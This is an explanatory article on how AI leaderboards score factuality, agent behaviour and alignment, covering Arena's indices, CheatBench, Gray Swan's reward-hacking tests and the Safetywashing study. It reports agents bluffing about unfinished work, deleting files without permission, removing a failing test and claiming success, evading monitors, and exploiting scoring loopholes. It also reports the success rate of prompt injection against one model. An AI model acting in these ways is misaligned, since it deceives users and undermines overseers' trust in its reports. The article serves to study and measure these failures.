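Arena's claim that models that aren't factual will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard" at this weight isn't true in general. In the example, A would stay ahead unless its factuality result fell below 20%. But leads at the top are usually much smaller than A's. In Arena's text ranking for 5–11 October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon was 18 points ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, which means winning about 52.6% of votes. In the two-model calculation, a factuality result below about 42% would cancel that lead.

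### What the factuality ranking found

Arena checked more than 2 million claims, from about 130,000 battles on its text leaderboard and 40,000 on its leaderboard for models with web search. About 87% of the claims in text battles were true, and 89% in search battles. Answers contained about 5 checkable claims on average without search and nearly 10 with it. A text answer therefore had about 0.65 false claims on average ($5 \times 0.13$) and a search answer about 1.1. Each statement in a search answer was slightly more reliable, but the whole answer contained more errors. (The two kinds of battle involve different questions, so this isn't a clean test of what search does.)

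Preference and factuality had only a weak positive correlation across models. As Arena raised the weight on factuality, the scores of OpenAI's GPT models and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed level, while those of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level. The scores of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply. Most open models' scores also fell, with exceptions such as Mistral Medium 3.5.

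Newer models were not reliably more accurate. The Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most factual, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, was the most factual Opus model released before version 4.8. Voters' approval had risen over time for nearly every company, but only OpenAI's factuality had also improved steadily, so companies had evidently found ways to please voters without getting more facts right.

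### How the factuality score treats silence and padding

Arena had to decide what happens when an answer makes no checkable claims.

| Checkable claims | Factuality result |
|---|---|
| Both answers make them | The formula decides |
| One answer makes them, and they are mostly true | Tie |
| One answer makes them, and they are mostly false | That answer loses |
| Neither answer makes them | The battle counts only as a human vote |

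An answer that says nothing checkable can therefore tie or win, but never lose. This removes the pressure to guess. On its own, the rule would also make it safe to say nothing, since an accurate answer only ties with an empty one. Arena relies on human votes to prevent this, and they probably will, because people penalise refusals heavily.

A less obvious weakness is that the formula averages over claims. Suppose an answer about a medicine makes four claims and gets one wrong, the dose. If the checker is certain about each claim, the answer's average is 75%. Adding six true but trivial facts, such as the year the medicine went on sale, raises the average to 90%, even though the dose is still wrong. A developer could improve both parts of the ranking by adding such facts, since voters also tend to like longer answers. Weighting claims by importance would help, but someone would have to decide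 which errors matter most.

The checker is also a system of language models. Arena argues that models are increasingly better than people at checking facts, and they are more likely to check every claim in an answer that contains ten. But the checker may accept a mistake that many websites repeat. Adjusting the probabilities makes them right on average for claims like those in the verified set, but not necessarily for every subject. Arena found the lowest accuracy on legal and government questions. Models may be worse at law, or the checker may have more trouble confirming true statements about it.

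The factuality ranking began as an optional view, so the default leaderboard continued to rank models by votes alone. The factuality ranking's confidence intervals tend to widen as facts are given more weight, because Arena has fewer fact-checked battles than votes.

### Scoring agents by what they do

When a model works as an agent, the user sees even less of what it does. The model may run dozens of commands and edit many files before it reports back. Arena opened an Agent Mode for this kind of work in June 2026, and in one week users gave it 160,480 tasks, from debugging code to financial research.

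Arena (2026) ranks agents without pairwise votes. The site assigns a model to each session at random and records how the session goes. A model's score on a signal is the difference between its average result and the average for a model picked at random. If 60% of a model's tasks succeed and the overall average is 52%, its score is 8 points. Random assignment matters because otherwise a model that attracted harder tasks would look worse than it is. The original leaderboard averaged five signals:

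| Signal | What Arena measured at launch |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | Whether the user's last click on a task was approval or disapproval |
| Praise or complaint | Whether the user's messages contained more praise than complaints |
| Steerability | Whether the agent fixed a mistake after the user corrected it |
| Bash recovery | How long the agent took to recover from a failed command |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent called a tool that doesn't exist |

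The first three depend on what users notice and say. A flattering agent might do well on them for the same reasons that GPT-4o earned approval in April 2025. The last two come from the computer the agent works on, so flattering the user doesn't improve them.

Two of these scoring rules rewarded the wrong thing. Steerability measured only how often an agent fixed a mistake after being corrected. Suppose one agent makes 2 mistakes in 100 turns and fixes 1, while another makes 20 and fixes 16. The first would score 50% and the second 80%. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) explains that agents received no credit for getting things right the first time, which put the newest models at a disadvantage because they needed fewer corrections. Since 30 September, Arena has evaluated every turn it can judge.

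Bash recovery had the same fault, since it considered only sessions in which a command had failed. It also counted any later successful command as a recovery, even an unrelated one. On 12 October, Arena replaced this measure with the number of failures per command, which it calls Bash Reliability. An LLM judge now decides what counts as a failure, because the earlier rules had flagged harmless events such as a search that found nothing. Many models changed position. Before the corrections, a developer who trained for these signals could have gained by letting an agent make small mistakes and fix them quickly.

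### The Arena Alignment Index

Arena had also noticed agents presenting incomplete work as finished, a behaviour it calls bluffing. Approval votes can't detect this, since users who believe the work is complete will click "approve". On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index for failures of this kind, comparing 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) lists three signals: unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion.

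GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the highest scorers, and newer generations did better than older ones. But Arena reports that even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run. The ranking also differs from the one based on votes. Grok 4.7 had been on the text leaderboard since September but wasn't in its top ten the week the index appeared.

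Real sessions have a clear advantage over invented scenarios because they involve the tasks and consequences that users face, but serious failures in them are uncommon. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study for the research organisation Transluce, examined 8,600 coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. In one case, an agent removed a test that it couldn't get to work, then reported that it had converted the tests successfully. Severe evasion of monitoring was about as common.

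Arena has 90,000 sessions, or about 3,300 per model. If a model fails in 2% of sessions, chance alone would move its measured rate by only about half a point either way. Detection errors are a greater worry. If 200 of 10,000 sessions contain a real failure, a detector that catches 90% of failures but wrongly flags 2% of clean sessions will find 180 real failures and raise 196 false alarms, so more than half of its flags will be wrong. If one model's writing style triggers more false alarms than another's, the ranking will partly reflect style. The best safeguard is to have people read random samples of flagged and unflagged sessions for every model and to publish the error rates.

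A detector can also miss failures. In Zhang's example, the agent's written reasoning mentions the removed test but its summary to the user does not, so a detector given only the summary would have less evidence. Missed failures could become a more serious problem if developers start to train models against such detectors. Mantas Mazeika of the Center for AI Safety, quoted in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, warns that models can learn during training that evading a monitor is the most efficient way to earn a reward.

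### Models that do well in one test and badly in another

Other organisations test agents in scenarios designed to tempt them to cheat. Mazeika's team built CheatBench, which measures how often models take shortcuts such as using a hidden answer key or copying someone else's work. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a set of 17 benchmarks that includes one for reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it exploits a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results for individual models.

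| Model | Arena Alignment Index | Gray Swan, reward hacking | CheatBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Among the highest scorers | 4.1% | 11% |
| Grok 4.7 | Among the highest scorers | 50.9% | 78% (listed as Grok) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | 62.8% | 75% (listed as Gemini) |

Claude Opus 5.5 does well everywhere, but Grok 4.7 is near the top of Arena's index and exploits the scoring in about half of Gray Swan's attempts. These results could both be correct, because how often a model cheats in ordinary use depends on how often loopholes appear as well as how readily it exploits them. If one session in 50 offers a loophole, a model that exploits half of those loopholes cheats in 1% of sessions, and a model that exploits 4% of them cheats in 0.08%. A difference of less than one percentage point is easy to miss among all the other things that can go wrong in a session. Arena's three signals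 also cover other failures, so an agent could exploit a test openly without being counted.

Arena's kind of evidence is more useful to a company that wants to predict how many sessions will go wrong next month. A company that plans to give an agent a new kind of task, with automatic tests the agent might cheat, should pay more attention to the scenarios.

The scenarios also have limits. Gray Swan's reward-hacking test has 25 of them, and running each many times doesn't make them more varied. Mazeika says that an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes control cheating, so a model's rate depends partly on the prompt. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, but says it pays for its public tests itself and keeps full control of the findings. Nvidia helped develop 12 of the 17 benchmarks, but its own Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result on prompt injection.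 Attackers who hid instructions in the content the model was processing succeeded 94.3% of the time.

### Safety or general capability?

A safety score may rise simply because models become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*. They collected many models' results on ordinary capability benchmarks and used principal component analysis to give each model a general capability score, based on the weighted combination of results that accounts for most of the differences between the models. They then calculated how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

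Many of the benchmarks correlated strongly with capability, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. Others did not, such as some tests of bias and of unethical behaviour in text-based games. If a benchmark mostly tracks capability, a company can present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which is what the paper's title refers to. Such a benchmark gives little evidence that work aimed specifically at safety has succeeded, but the property it measures can still be important. Accurate medical answers, for example, are good for patients even if producing them only takes a more capable model.

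The factuality ranking does fairly well in this comparison because it doesn't seem to measure mostly capability. If it did, the newest models should lead, but the most factual Gemini models are old, and several newer versions of Claude Opus did worse than 4.5. The reward-hacking results don't look like a plain measure of capability either, since a weak model may cheat less often only because it can't find the loophole.

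The Alignment Index is harder to defend on present evidence. Steady improvement from one generation to the next could mean that developers are making agents more honest, or only that agents are getting better at their work and have fewer failures to hide. Suppose an older model fails 40% of its tasks and hides one failure in ten, while a newer one fails 10% and hides one in five. The older model hides a failure in 4% of all tasks and the newer one in 2%, so the newer model appears more honest although it is twice as likely to hide a failure when it has one. Reporting the share of failures that agents hide would separate the two explanations. Users also need the overall rate, because it shows how often they will receive bad work without knowing it.

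*Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviours, from honesty to scheming. A language model scored the responses, and the researchers compared its scores with those of human judges. Models that did well on one behaviour tended to do well on others, which the researchers describe as a general alignment factor, similar to the general factor in human intelligence tests.

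A common factor can have several causes. Some developers may train all these behaviours more carefully than others, or more capable models may recognise more often what a scenario requires. The judge might also give higher marks on everything to a model whose manner it favours, much as style and overall preference were almost inseparable in Feuer and colleagues' experiment. Comparing models of similar capability would help to rule out the capability explanation, and replacing the judge would test whether its preferences contribute. Grok 4.7 did well on Arena's three signals but badly when a test gave it a chance to cheat, which is a reason not to expect too much of a single alignment score.
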